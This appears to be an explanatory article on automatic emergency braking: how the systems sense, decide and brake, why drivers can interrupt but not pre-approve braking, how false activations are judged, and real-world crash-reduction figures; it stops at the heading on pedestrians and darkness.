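# Automatic Braking and Collision Avoidance: When Should People Be Able to Override the Machine?

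## What does it mean for a machine to act on another machine by itself?

A car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) can brake for a pedestrian whom its driver has not yet seen. Sensors detect the pedestrian, software predicts a collision, and the system applies the brakes while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator. AEB is the most familiar of the systems that prevent collisions by acting directly on a vehicle, an aircraft or a piece of machinery. These systems all use automatic intervention, which means a physical action, such as braking or turning, that a system takes without a person approving it first.

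Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is now ordinary equipment. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to put it on at least 95% of the cars, vans and pickups they sell in the United States. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have done so for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by insurers.) The commitment was easy to meet, since a system could qualify by taking 10 mph off the car's speed in a single test at 12 or 25 mph. A much harder federal standard takes effect in 2029, though the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed in November 2026 to delay it until 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives as one reason that current systems still have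 trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

### The parts of the loop

That federal standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes a test in which a child-sized dummy is hidden behind two cars parked at the side of a track. The dummy walks out at 5 km/h into the path of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h. The car must stop without hitting the dummy and without anyone touching the brake pedal.

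To pass, the car needs several parts to work in sequence, starting with the sensors. According to the buyers' guide *Automatic Emergency Braking*, most cars use cameras, radar or both, and some add lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser light. Radar is good at measuring distance and closing speed, while the camera image contains the information about what the object is. A learned classifier, a model trained on examples, extracts that information by assigning sensor data to categories such as pedestrian, vehicle or nothing.

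Most children near a road are standing safely on the pavement, so the car should not brake every time it detects one. A further piece of software, the decision logic, predicts where the car and the child are going, checks whether the driver is already doing something effective, and estimates the time to collision. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the international counterpart of the American standard, defines that time as the distance to the target divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the time is short enough, the logic sends a command to an actuator, the device that turns a command into physical force. Here the actuator is the braking system, and the equipment under control is the car.

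The last part of the system is the driver, who acts on the car through the same brakes and steering, and the decision logic has to take those actions into account. The system is a loop because braking changes the speed and the distance, which the sensors then measure again. If the child jumps back, the system may release the brakes, as the UN regulation expressly permits.

A thermostat also acts on another machine by itself, switching a boiler on when the temperature drops below a set value, but it reacts to one measured quantity and doesn't need to recognise what is in the room. AEB is "cognitive" control in the narrow sense that its actions depend on recognising what is in the scene. It can therefore make a kind of error that a thermostat cannot. The American standard includes a test in which the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate, 25 mm thick, of the sort that road crews lay over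 a trench. A radar could measure the distance to the plate perfectly, but braking hard would still be a mistake because a car can drive over it.

### Which systems learn from examples

Not every system that intervenes automatically contains a learned model. Camera-based AEB generally does, because hand-written rules have never been very good at recognising pedestrians across the full range of postures, clothing and lighting. It is harder to tell how much of a given car's decision rests on the model, because AEB systems are proprietary, as NHTSA notes in the explanation published with its standard, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The legal definitions describe what the system does and leave the method open, so a radar system with fixed thresholds and no trained model would count as AEB if it passed the tests. Driverless cars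 rely more heavily on learned models, both to recognise other road users and to predict what they will do next.

Automatic systems in aviation mostly don't use neural networks. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and pulls up when a crash is imminent. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that repeatedly pushed the nose down before two fatal crashes, acted on readings from a single sensor and is more like a thermostat than a pedestrian detector that uses a neural network. An exception is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, for which researchers trained neural networks to replace a very large table of precomputed advice.

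The cases without a learned model are still relevant to override, because a pilot or driver faces much the same problem whether a bad command comes from a neural network or a faulty sensor. They are much less useful for understanding how a classifier fails.

### Warning, advising, intervening, controlling

These systems also differ in how much they leave to the person. Forward collision warning only alerts the driver, with a flashing symbol and an alarm, and the driver has to do the rest. TCAS advises the pilots of two converging aircraft, typically telling one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves. AEB intervenes briefly, then returns control to the driver, who remains responsible for the car throughout. A driverless taxi controls the vehicle continuously, and avoiding collisions is just one of its tasks, along with steering, keeping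 to a lane and stopping at lights.

A single product can fill more than one of these roles. An AEB system, as NHTSA uses the term, warns the driver, brakes if the driver does not respond, and adds force if the driver brakes too weakly.

The usual scale for automation in cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts systems by how much of the driving they perform "on a sustained basis". The examples below come from SAE's public chart.

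| Level | Name | Example | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Automatic emergency braking, blind spot warning | The person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control | The person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together | The person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Traffic jam chauffeur | The system, until it requests a takeover |
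| 4 | High driving automation | Local driverless taxi | The system, within set limits |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, everywhere and in all conditions | The system |

AEB does not fit neatly into the SAE levels. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) reproduces a chart that lists it at Level 0, under "warnings and momentary assistance", but the standard itself excludes AEB from the classification because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. A system listed at Level 0 can still brake hard. The UN regulation requires an emergency braking command of at least 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, which is far more forceful than anything a Level 2 system does while keeping a car in its lane. The levels describe how long and how completely a system drives, and indicate little about how much force it may use against the driver's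 wishes.

From Level 3 upwards, the driving system is responsible for collision avoidance. At Level 4 there may be no driver to override it, and pedals and a steering wheel "may or may not be installed", according to SAE's chart (2021). American rules are moving in the same direction. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation.

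### Braking for nothing, and failing to brake

A false activation is an intervention when no collision is imminent. A missed activation is a failure to act, or to act in time, when a collision is imminent. The steel plate test checks for false activation, as does a companion test in which the car drives between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. In both, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to whatever the driver is already applying.

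Both definitions depend on the word "imminent", but neither the American standard nor the UN regulation gives a numerical threshold for it in its definitions. The UN regulation says that systems should avoid braking "where the driver would not recognise an impending collision". That test is reasonable for a steel plate, but it works less well for the child behind the parked cars, whom the driver may not recognise as a danger until after the car has braked. In real traffic, if the car stops and no collision follows, it can also be hard to tell whether one would have happened without the braking.

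A collision does not always mean that the system failed to activate, because it can act as soon as its makers intended and still only reduce the force of the impact. In its original 2020 form, the UN regulation allowed a passenger car that started at 60 km/h to pass even if it hit a pedestrian at up to 45 km/h.

A system that brakes on weaker evidence will miss fewer pedestrians but brake unnecessarily for more steel plates. A missed activation endangers whoever is in front of the car, while a false one endangers its occupants and whoever is following behind.

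### Three ways to overrule the machine

An override is any human act that prevents, stops or replaces an automatic intervention. It takes three forms, which differ mainly in when the person acts.

Approval comes before the action, when the system proposes it and a person must consent. Interruption happens while the action is under way, for instance when a driver steers around the obstacle or floors the accelerator. Switching off happens in advance, perhaps before the journey starts, and applies to every intervention the system would otherwise make. The UN regulation covers interruption and switching off under separate headings, with different conditions for each. Transport Canada, a government department, likewise tells drivers they can override the braking by turning the wheel, and that a system they have switched off will come back on the next time they start the car.

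None of these documents mentions approval. The definition in *Automatic emergency braking (AEB)*, from BSI, the British national standards body, in effect rules it out, because the system brakes "even if the driver takes no action". The first version, from January 2020, at least had the system warn the driver before braking, but the versions since June 2020 leave out the warning.

The child dummy test shows why the system doesn't ask the driver for consent before braking. The parked cars stand at least 2.2 metres from the middle of the approaching car's path, a distance the dummy covers in about 1.6 seconds at 5 km/h. A car at 50 km/h moves ten times as fast, so if the two are going to meet, the car is about 22 metres away when the dummy comes into view. Even ideal brakes on a dry track need about 10 metres to stop the car from that speed. This leaves roughly 12 metres, or a little under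 0.9 seconds, for the system to detect the child, decide and build up brake pressure.

Asking the driver for approval before braking would add a delay. In some of the American standard's tests with another car ahead, a mechanical controller presses the brake pedal 1.0 second after the warning. If a driver could read a prompt and consent that quickly, the car would still travel almost 14 metres in the meantime. It would then have 8 metres left but need 10 to stop, so it would hit the child even if there were no other delay.

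A person would probably need more than one second to approve the braking, too. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) measured how long people took to respond when an automated car handed control back to them, then multiplied the result by 1.35 to allow for surprise, giving an average of 3.55 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 49 metres in that time, which would put it 27 metres past the place where the child was crossing. Pulling a trigger to resume driving differs from approving a brake command, and someone already watching the road might well respond faster. Response times are also hard to measure outside the laboratory. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic conflicts often have no clear moment at which to start timing, and that drivers often act in anticipation, as when they slow for a car approaching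 a red light. But the true response time would have to be a quarter of this estimate for approval to be workable here.

A faster prompt would not make driver approval workable. To give meaningful consent, a driver has to see the child and judge that braking is right, and a driver who has done both can simply brake. Approval would therefore fail when the driver has noticed nothing, which is the situation AEB exists for. Approval makes more sense when events unfold slowly. An air traffic controller who learns that two aircraft will come too close in ten minutes has time to consider a computer's suggested turn and reject it. For emergency braking, the practical options are to let the driver interrupt the braking or switch the system off.

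### Safe for what, and where

If nobody can check a decision before it takes effect, the system has to be checked before the car goes on sale. That depends on knowing its operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions engineers designed it for. The American standard, for example, covers pedestrians only at car speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, on dry roads without rain or fog, and in light of at least 2,000 lux or at most 0.2 lux, which leaves out dusk and most lit streets.

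A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Passed tests are part of the evidence, but the people making the argument also have to explain why a car that stopped for a dummy on a dry track can be expected to stop for a child in a raincoat.

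## How does a car decide to brake?

AEB software repeats its loop of sensing and deciding ten or more times a second. It has to detect and label objects, combine camera and radar measurements, track each object over time and predict its own car's path. Engineers have traditionally used learned models for the early steps and written the final test for whether to brake by hand, although some newer systems use a learned model for that too.

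### From sensor data to a predicted path

A camera image contains no direct measurement of distance. A learned detector draws a box around each object, with a class label and a confidence score, and the software must then estimate how far away the object is. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) does this for a simulated car by projecting the bottom edge of each box onto the road, which it treats as flat. On a hill, this method would put objects at the wrong distance.

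Radar doesn't have this problem with distance, but it is poor at identifying objects, and metal surroundings can interfere with it. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Emergency Braking* describes a televised demonstration of an early Mercedes-Benz system that used radar to warn the driver and prime the brakes. The system failed to activate in simulated fog, and a journalist drove the car into another Mercedes. The company's engineers later blamed the garage's steel interior.

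The class label matters mainly because it changes the prediction. A parked car one metre outside the lane will almost certainly still be there a second later. A pedestrian in the same place could be in the lane within about 0.7 seconds at a walking pace of 5 km/h, so the software has to allow for a wider range of future positions. The label can also determine whether the system responds to an object at all. The emergency brake that Hiratsuka and colleagues built responds to seven classes: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train and truck. A fallen tree would not trigger it, even if the tree were clearly visible in the image.

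When a car has both radar and a camera, the software first has to determine whether they have detected the same object. On the Volvo city buses in Gong and Wang's *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (2026), the radar and the camera can each report 24 objects at once. To reconstruct what a bus had detected, Gong and Wang matched the objects in the two lists, then used the radar for the distance ahead and the camera for sideways position and width. A wrong match would give one object the label of another.

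Engineers also have to choose what the car does when its sensors disagree. If it brakes only when both the radar and the camera detect something, it will have fewer false activations but miss more real hazards. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system that requires both. The radar selects a small patch of the camera image, and an edge-detection step checks that patch for an object. The system brakes only if this check finds an object, the object is between 3 and 25 metres away, and the time to collision, minus a one-second allowance, is under 2.5 seconds.

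A single camera frame gives an object's position but not its speed. To estimate speed, the software has to recognise the same object in successive frames, which takes time. Hiratsuka and colleagues' system needs at least six measurements, taken ten times a second, so it has no closing speed for the first half second. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate emergency brake, designed for an automated research vehicle, that can act on position alone. If an object is already within stopping distance and in the way, the vehicle can brake before it has a reliable speed estimate.

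Tracking can also fail. Hao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events*, report that a tracked object's identity number sometimes changes. Their employer, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, requires the car to track an object for a certain time before braking for it. A new number restarts that check, so the car brakes late. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a related fault: its software discarded an object's history whenever it reclassified the object.

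The software also has to predict the path of its own car. A common method assumes that the car will keep its current speed and rate of turn, so the prediction is wrong whenever the driver is about to steer differently. For example, a car pulling out around a parked van may briefly point at something the driver intends to avoid.

In *BLInD*, Pegado, Hire and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network at the driving software company Wayve to predict several plausible paths for a car. The network uses only the car's recent speed, curvature and indicator signals, plus the type of vehicle. In their test, the emergency brake triggers only if all ten predicted paths end in a collision. On about 98,000 harmless samples chosen to provoke mistakes, this reduced the false activation rate to 0.06%, from 1.51% with a single extrapolated path. The network still scored 98.7% on 228 collision scenarios.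 Both methods were given the other road users' future movements from the recordings, so the improvement covers only mistakes in predicting the driver's own path.

Once the software has a path, it checks for obstacles in the strip of road the car will cover. A wide strip takes in parked cars and kerbs, which can cause false braking, so Hiratsuka and colleagues narrowed theirs to 1.3 metres on each side. A narrow strip can miss real hazards, however. In one set of simulated drives, 12 at-fault collisions remained, and six involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side that entered the strip too late or never.

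The shape of the strip also matters, especially on bends, where the corners of a car swing outside the line its wheels follow. Pan and colleagues placed an obstacle at the outer edge of a simulated vehicle's path and tested a range of speeds and turning radii. With a simple four-sided monitoring area, the vehicle always detected the obstacle, but in 36.1% of trials it did so too late to stop and hit it. With an area that matched the path swept by the bodywork, the vehicle never hit the obstacle.

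### The last moment to brake

In rule-based systems like Li Auto's, the software then picks the most relevant object and calculates the time to collision. The simple formula is distance divided by closing speed. If two cars are travelling 5 metres apart at the same speed, their closing speed is zero, so this formula gives an infinite time to collision even if the car in front has just started to brake hard. Pan and colleagues therefore also include the difference in acceleration.

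Suppose the obstacle is stationary and the brakes act instantly, slowing the car at a steady 8 m/s². A car travelling at *v* m/s needs *v*²/(2 × 8) metres to stop. Dividing that distance by *v* gives the time to collision at which it must start braking, *v*/16 seconds. From 50 km/h, the car needs 12 metres and must start braking at least 0.87 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. From 100 km/h, it needs 48 metres and must start at least 1.74 seconds before. (The 10-metre stop from 50 km/h in the previous section assumed ideal brakes, which stop the car slightly sooner.)

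Swerving follows a different formula. To miss the obstacle, the car has to move sideways by roughly its own width, say 1.8 metres. If it can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², it moves ½ × 6 × *t*² metres in *t* seconds, and reaches 1.8 metres after 0.77 seconds. Forward speed does not appear in this formula, so the car has to start swerving the same number of seconds before impact at any speed.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest time to brake | Latest time to swerve | How much earlier braking must start |
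|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 0.52 s | 0.77 s | Braking can start later |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 0.87 s | 0.77 s | 0.09 s |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 1.39 s | 0.77 s | 0.61 s |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 1.74 s | 0.77 s | 0.96 s |
| 130 km/h | 82 m | 2.26 s | 0.77 s | 1.48 s |

The last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve coincide at about 45 km/h. Below that speed, the car can still stop in time after it is too late for the driver to swerve, so the system can wait until then to brake. At that point a collision is almost certain without braking, so there is little risk of braking unnecessarily. Above 45 km/h, the system has to brake while the driver can still swerve. At 100 km/h, it must act almost a second before the last moment to swerve, and a driver who has seen the obstacle may be planning to steer around it in that time. This makes false activations harder to avoid at high speed.

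If the system waits anyway and starts braking from 100 km/h only when the obstacle is 0.77 seconds away, the car has about 21.5 metres left to slow down and hits the obstacle at 74 km/h.

The crossover speed depends on the size of the swerve. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites an analysis by Hattori and colleagues that puts it at 18.6 m/s, or 67 km/h, which would correspond to a swerve of about 4 metres in the formulas above. Avoiding a crossing pedestrian may take a much smaller swerve. In simulations for *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022), an automatic swerve could still avoid a pedestrian when started 0.42 seconds before impact, which would lower the crossover speed to about 24 km/h. A human driver would probably need longer, since steering also takes time to build up.

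When the obstacle is moving, how late a car can brake depends on the closing speed. A car at 100 km/h approaching another at a steady 80 km/h has to lose only 20 km/h, and could in principle wait to brake until 0.35 seconds before it would otherwise hit. The difficult cases at high speed are stationary or slow-moving obstacles, such as the end of a traffic jam.

Some systems deliberately wait to brake until the driver can no longer steer clear. In *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025) simulated an AEB system that brakes only when three conditions are met: it predicts a crash less than 1.25 seconds away, braking can wait no longer, and the driver can no longer steer clear. It also stays inactive while the driver is accelerating hard enough. The researchers, mostly from the car supplier Bosch, replayed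 925 real crashes at German intersections. With one radar and one camera, the system prevented 36.4% of them.

Zimmermann and colleagues then identified the most likely reason for each failure. Slippery roads were the largest cause, accounting for 27.7% of the 925 crashes, because the system assumed it could brake at 9 m/s² when the tyres did not have enough grip. Waiting until the driver could no longer steer clear accounted for 14.5%, and late detection for 12.6%. When the researchers removed the steering condition and gave the system the true road friction, it prevented 62.3% of the crashes. But the simulation included only crashes, so it could not measure how many false activations the earlier braking would cause.

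Regulators have made a similar compromise. *Will it stop?* (2026), a set of tests on commercial cars, describes a shift in regulatory requirements from avoiding collisions at up to 40 km/h to reducing their force at up to 60 km/h. The time a driver has left to steer is probably also part of why current systems have trouble with the faster tests in the new American standard.

### How certain the system has to be

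Above the crossover speed, the system has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that the car will hit something if it does not brake. Let C_false be the cost of a false activation, including the risk that the car behind runs into this one, and C_miss the cost of a missed activation. If the car brakes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, because the braking was unnecessary with probability 1 − *p*. If it does not brake, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

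(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) compares the harm of an unnoticed collision with that of a false alarm and suggests, as an example, that the unnoticed collision might be ten times as bad. The car should then brake when the probability of a collision exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If an unnoticed collision is a thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

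The rule assumes that braking prevents the collision, but in practice it may only reduce the force of the impact, which raises the threshold for braking. The rule also compares braking now with never braking, while a real system can decide again a tenth of a second later with better information. As long as there is still room to stop, waiting does little harm, and the system may detect that the pedestrian has stopped at the kerb. This is a good reason to delay braking even when the probability is already above the threshold.

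Mihalascu notes in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that most systems respond in stages, and the same formula helps explain why. A false warning is a minor annoyance, so C_false is small and the system can warn on weak evidence. C_false is larger for unnecessary partial braking and largest for an unnecessary emergency stop. The demonstration system in Betschinske and Peters (2025), *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, brakes partially below 1.6 seconds to collision and fully below 0.6 seconds. These thresholds are based on an early commercial system from 2009. Full braking at 8 m/s², starting 0.6 seconds before collision, can stop a car travelling at about 35 km/h. At higher speeds, the car relies on the earlier partial braking to remove the rest of the speed.

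Zimmermann and colleagues use partial braking to act on evidence that would not justify an emergency stop under safety rules. Their second system brakes at 4 m/s² in response to radio messages from other vehicles, up to 2 seconds before a predicted crash. Only the car's own sensors can trigger full braking. In the simulation, the combination prevented 88.3% of the crashes. The simulation assumed that every vehicle had a working radio and that every message within range arrived.

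Even a very accurate system can brake needlessly far more often than it brakes for a real emergency, because emergencies are rare. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a car meets one emergency every 100,000 km, averages 50 km/h and decides whether to brake ten times a second. It makes 72 million decisions in the 2,000 hours it takes to drive that distance. If it wrongly decides to brake once in every million decisions, it produces 72 false activations per emergency. Even if it catches every emergency, only one activation in 73 is justified. To get down to one false activation per emergency, it could make only one such mistake in 72 million decisions.

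A system can reduce its error rate by waiting until several frames show the same thing. Suppose a detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian in one frame out of a thousand. If the errors are independent, it will make the same mistake in three given consecutive frames only once in a billion times. Betschinske and Peters's demonstration system waits until it has predicted a collision for more than 0.3 seconds. Pan and colleagues require two or three consecutive scans, at ten scans a second, except when a large object is already very close.

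Waiting for the second and third frames takes 0.2 seconds, and at 50 km/h the car travels 2.8 metres in that time. If the first frame came at the last moment when braking could have prevented a collision, the car now hits the obstacle at 24 km/h. The system can avoid this by starting its count earlier, but not when a child has just appeared from behind a parked car.

The gain also depends heavily on the errors being independent, and many are not. A shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one frame will probably look like one in the next, because the road, the light and the classifier have barely changed. If each error has a 90% chance of carrying over to the next frame, the chance of three in a row is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in 1,200, which is barely better than the one in 1,000 for a single frame. Pan and colleagues tested their confirmation rule in 400,000 simulated encounters with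 independent random noise, so their results are a poor guide to errors that persist. A second type of sensor is more useful here, since a shadow does not produce a radar echo.

### Deciding afterwards whether the braking was false

To measure or reduce false activations, engineers first have to agree on what counts as one. Betschinske and Peters found three meanings of a "required" intervention in the literature: the driver would have wanted it, the situation was objectively dangerous, or a collision would have happened without it. An intervention can be required in one sense but not another. For example, a driver may welcome braking for a cyclist who was going to pass half a metre away, even though there would have been no collision.

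Betschinske and Peters turn the third meaning into a rule. They imagine a car that follows the recorded path from the moment the system predicted a collision but keeps its acceleration constant, which removes any later braking by the driver. They then compare this imaginary car with the recorded movements of the other road user. The activation was justified if the two outlines touch and false if they don't.

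They tested the rule on drone recordings covering about 58,600 km of driving, as if each recorded car had their demonstration system. After they removed incomplete and faulty recordings, 204 activations remained. The rule classified 36 as true and 168 as false. Three people with a background in automotive engineering also rated each event. On average, the raters agreed with the rule more than with each other, and all three gave the same overall rating in only 73% of cases.

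The driver's own reaction makes it harder to tell whether an activation was justified. If a driver brakes at the same moment as the system and the car stops in time, nobody can observe what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The imaginary car accounts for a driver who brakes, but not for one who steers. The rule treats the recorded path as the one the driver always meant to take, so it can classify a justified activation as false when the driver swerves to avoid a crash or a pedestrian jumps out of the way. Betschinske and Peters accept these errors because they would rather count a good activation as false than miss a bad one.

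Their rule can also be too lenient. At least one rater was neutral or disagreed about 21 of the 36 activations that the rule classified as true. In 18 of those 21, the driver was still accelerating or had only just begun to brake, and changing the car's acceleration by much less than 1 m/s² would have prevented the collision. Most drivers would presumably have made that change without help.

Gong and Wang use the driver's reaction as evidence of whether an activation was false. They studied recordings from 20 London buses that represent what they call a "shadow-mode or non-intervention" setting, in which the software's decisions to brake do not necessarily reach the brakes. They count an activation as false if the time to collision was above a limit or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds. The limit is 1.4 seconds or the time to collision at which gentle braking at 3 m/s² would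 have to start for a stationary obstacle, whichever is longer. Of 123 activations, 63 were false by this definition: 21 because of the time to collision alone, 21 because of the driver alone and 21 for both reasons.

The second test is questionable because AEB exists for drivers who have not noticed the danger. If such a driver fails to brake and a cyclist swerves out of the way, Gong and Wang's method records a false activation. The method can also miss a false activation if the driver happens to brake for a red light just after the software has reacted to a shadow. The 63 events are better treated as possible mistakes to inspect more closely than as confirmed ones.

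Manufacturers have to make these judgements on a much larger scale. Li Auto's cars produce thousands of activations a day, and Hao and colleagues trained a model to sort them into true, false and delayed. The ratio of true to false to delayed activations in their data is about 50:1:1. About 1% of the events that people had labelled as true were really false or delayed, so the labellers missed roughly one false or delayed activation for every four they found. When the model was set to find 90% of the false activations, about 60% of the ones it flagged were really false, so people still check what it flags.

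### Learning when to brake

Hand-written thresholds work poorly with noisy sensors and unusual traffic, so several groups have begun replacing them with learned models. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Li Auto in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* that they believe is the first of its kind in mass production. Earlier stages of the software still detect and track objects. The model takes in three seconds of positions, speeds and accelerations for the car and everything around it, and produces a score for whether to brake.

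The main difficulty was a shortage of labelled emergencies. Wang and colleagues had about 10,000 labelled events but up to a billion short recordings of ordinary driving. They trained one network, the teacher, to label the recordings for a second network, the student, and adjusted the teacher according to how well the student did on the labelled events. In its basic form, this made the student better at avoiding collisions but much more likely to brake unnecessarily, because the teacher's mistakes fed back into its own training. The two changes that helped most were to stop using doubtful human labels to correct the teacher and to apply a simple hand-written rule that rejected any label of danger when the time to collision was more than 10 seconds.

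In simulation, Wang and colleagues scored each version from 0 to 100 on 2,000 accident scenarios and 6,000 harmless but misleading ones. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Version | Reducing or avoiding collisions | Avoiding unnecessary braking |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Learned from labelled events only | 47.9 | 92.7 |
| Basic teacher and student | 62.4 | 81.7 |
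| Final method | 67.8 | 97.7 |

A network trained only on labelled events was therefore slightly worse overall than the old rules. One likely reason is that a fifth of its samples called for braking, far more than on any real road. A model trained on such data can produce scores far too high to use as probabilities, which matters if engineers want to compare them with the threshold derived above.

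Li Auto then ran the model for 10 million km without connecting it to the brakes, while experts reviewed every decision to brake. They judged more than 100 to be justified for each false one. The illustration had 72 false activations per emergency. The ratios differ so much partly because the model makes fewer mistakes, and probably also because the experts counted many events as justified that would not have ended in a crash. Once the model was connected to the brakes, the cars covered more than a billion kilometres in six months and drove 35% farther per accident than with rules alone. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of accidents or say how similar the two groups of cars and journeys were, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the model.

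Hiratsuka and colleagues added an emergency brake to a car driven by a learned model, which turns camera images and navigation data directly into acceleration and steering. In simulation, the model alone often drove into slower or stationary vehicles, and in 64% of its frontal collisions its final plan included no braking. The emergency brake uses a learned detector to find obstacles and hand-written rules to decide when to slow down. It reduced the average number of scenes with at-fault collisions from 34 to 11 out of 150, but the researchers had tuned it on the same scenes, so it may do less well elsewhere. It also created new problems. In the first set of runs, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25, and the car caused collisions in three scenes that it had previously completed with full marks.

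## How many crashes does automatic braking prevent, and how often does it brake for nothing?

Hiratsuka and colleagues could run the same simulated drives with and without their emergency brake. Nobody can do that on real roads, so researchers compare the crash records of cars with and without AEB.

The largest of these comparisons suggests that AEB roughly halves rear-end crashes. The reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists is closer to a tenth. Nobody has a comparable figure for false activations, because police don't file a report when a car brakes for nothing and then drives on.

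### Rear-end crashes

The main American evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The partnership's 2025 study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, covers 98 million vehicles that nine carmakers sold in the United States. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matched these vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million had been in a crash between 2016 and 2023.

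Police reports contain no record of how far each car had travelled, and a car that rarely leaves the garage will have few crashes with or without AEB. PARTS therefore used a second type of crash as a measure of exposure to traffic. It compared how often each group of cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle ran into them from behind. More time in traffic should increase both numbers, while AEB, which responds only to what is in front, should reduce only the first. The estimate is

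reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, without AEB).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars with AEB struck another vehicle 600 times and were struck 1,200 times, a ratio of 0.5. If cars without AEB struck another vehicle 900 times and were struck 900 times, their ratio is 1, and the estimated reduction in striking crashes is 50%. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather, speed limit and type of vehicle.

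The actual reduction was 49%. It rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023, so newer systems seem to work better. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to estimate the effect on more serious crashes. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance but not other sources of error.

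| Crashes counted | Reduction in rear-end crashes | Reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes (for pedestrians and cyclists, only those with a possible injury or worse) | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) |
| Suspected injury or death | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

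The reduction is larger for injury crashes than for all crashes, probably because AEB makes some crashes less severe without preventing them. If a car brakes late and only dents a bumper, that still counts as a crash but not as an injury crash. PARTS cannot distinguish these cases from crashes that AEB prevented altogether.

The effect is smaller for the most serious crashes. PARTS suggests these may involve very high speeds or impaired drivers that AEB cannot compensate for. The data included too few deaths to estimate the effect on fatal crashes.

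The 49% estimate is less certain than its narrow confidence intervals suggest. Every car with AEB in the study also had forward collision warning, so some of the benefit must come from drivers who heard the alarm and braked themselves. The data also show only whether a car left the factory with AEB. Some drivers will have switched it off, so the estimate probably understates the system's effect when it is on.

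Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high. A cautious driver who keeps a long gap rarely runs into the car ahead but may still get hit from behind. If cautious people were more likely to buy cars with AEB when it was optional, the estimate would include some crashes that their caution prevented. For model years from 2020 on, so few cars lacked AEB that PARTS had to subtract an estimate of how much safer newer cars are for other reasons.

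False activations can make AEB look more effective than it is. If AEB stops a car for no reason and another driver runs into it, the method counts that crash as a sign of exposure to traffic. If AEB led to 5% more crashes in which the equipped car was hit from behind, the true reduction in crashes in which it hit the car ahead would be about 47%, not 49%. PARTS assumes that AEB does not affect how often cars are hit from behind, and cites comparisons based on miles travelled as support, but its method cannot measure that effect because it assumes the effect is zero.

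AEB was less effective in bad weather, for older drivers and for full-size pickups. PARTS also found that among vehicles with AEB, each 1,000-pound decrease in weight was associated with about 4% fewer rear-end crashes.

### Pedestrians and darkness

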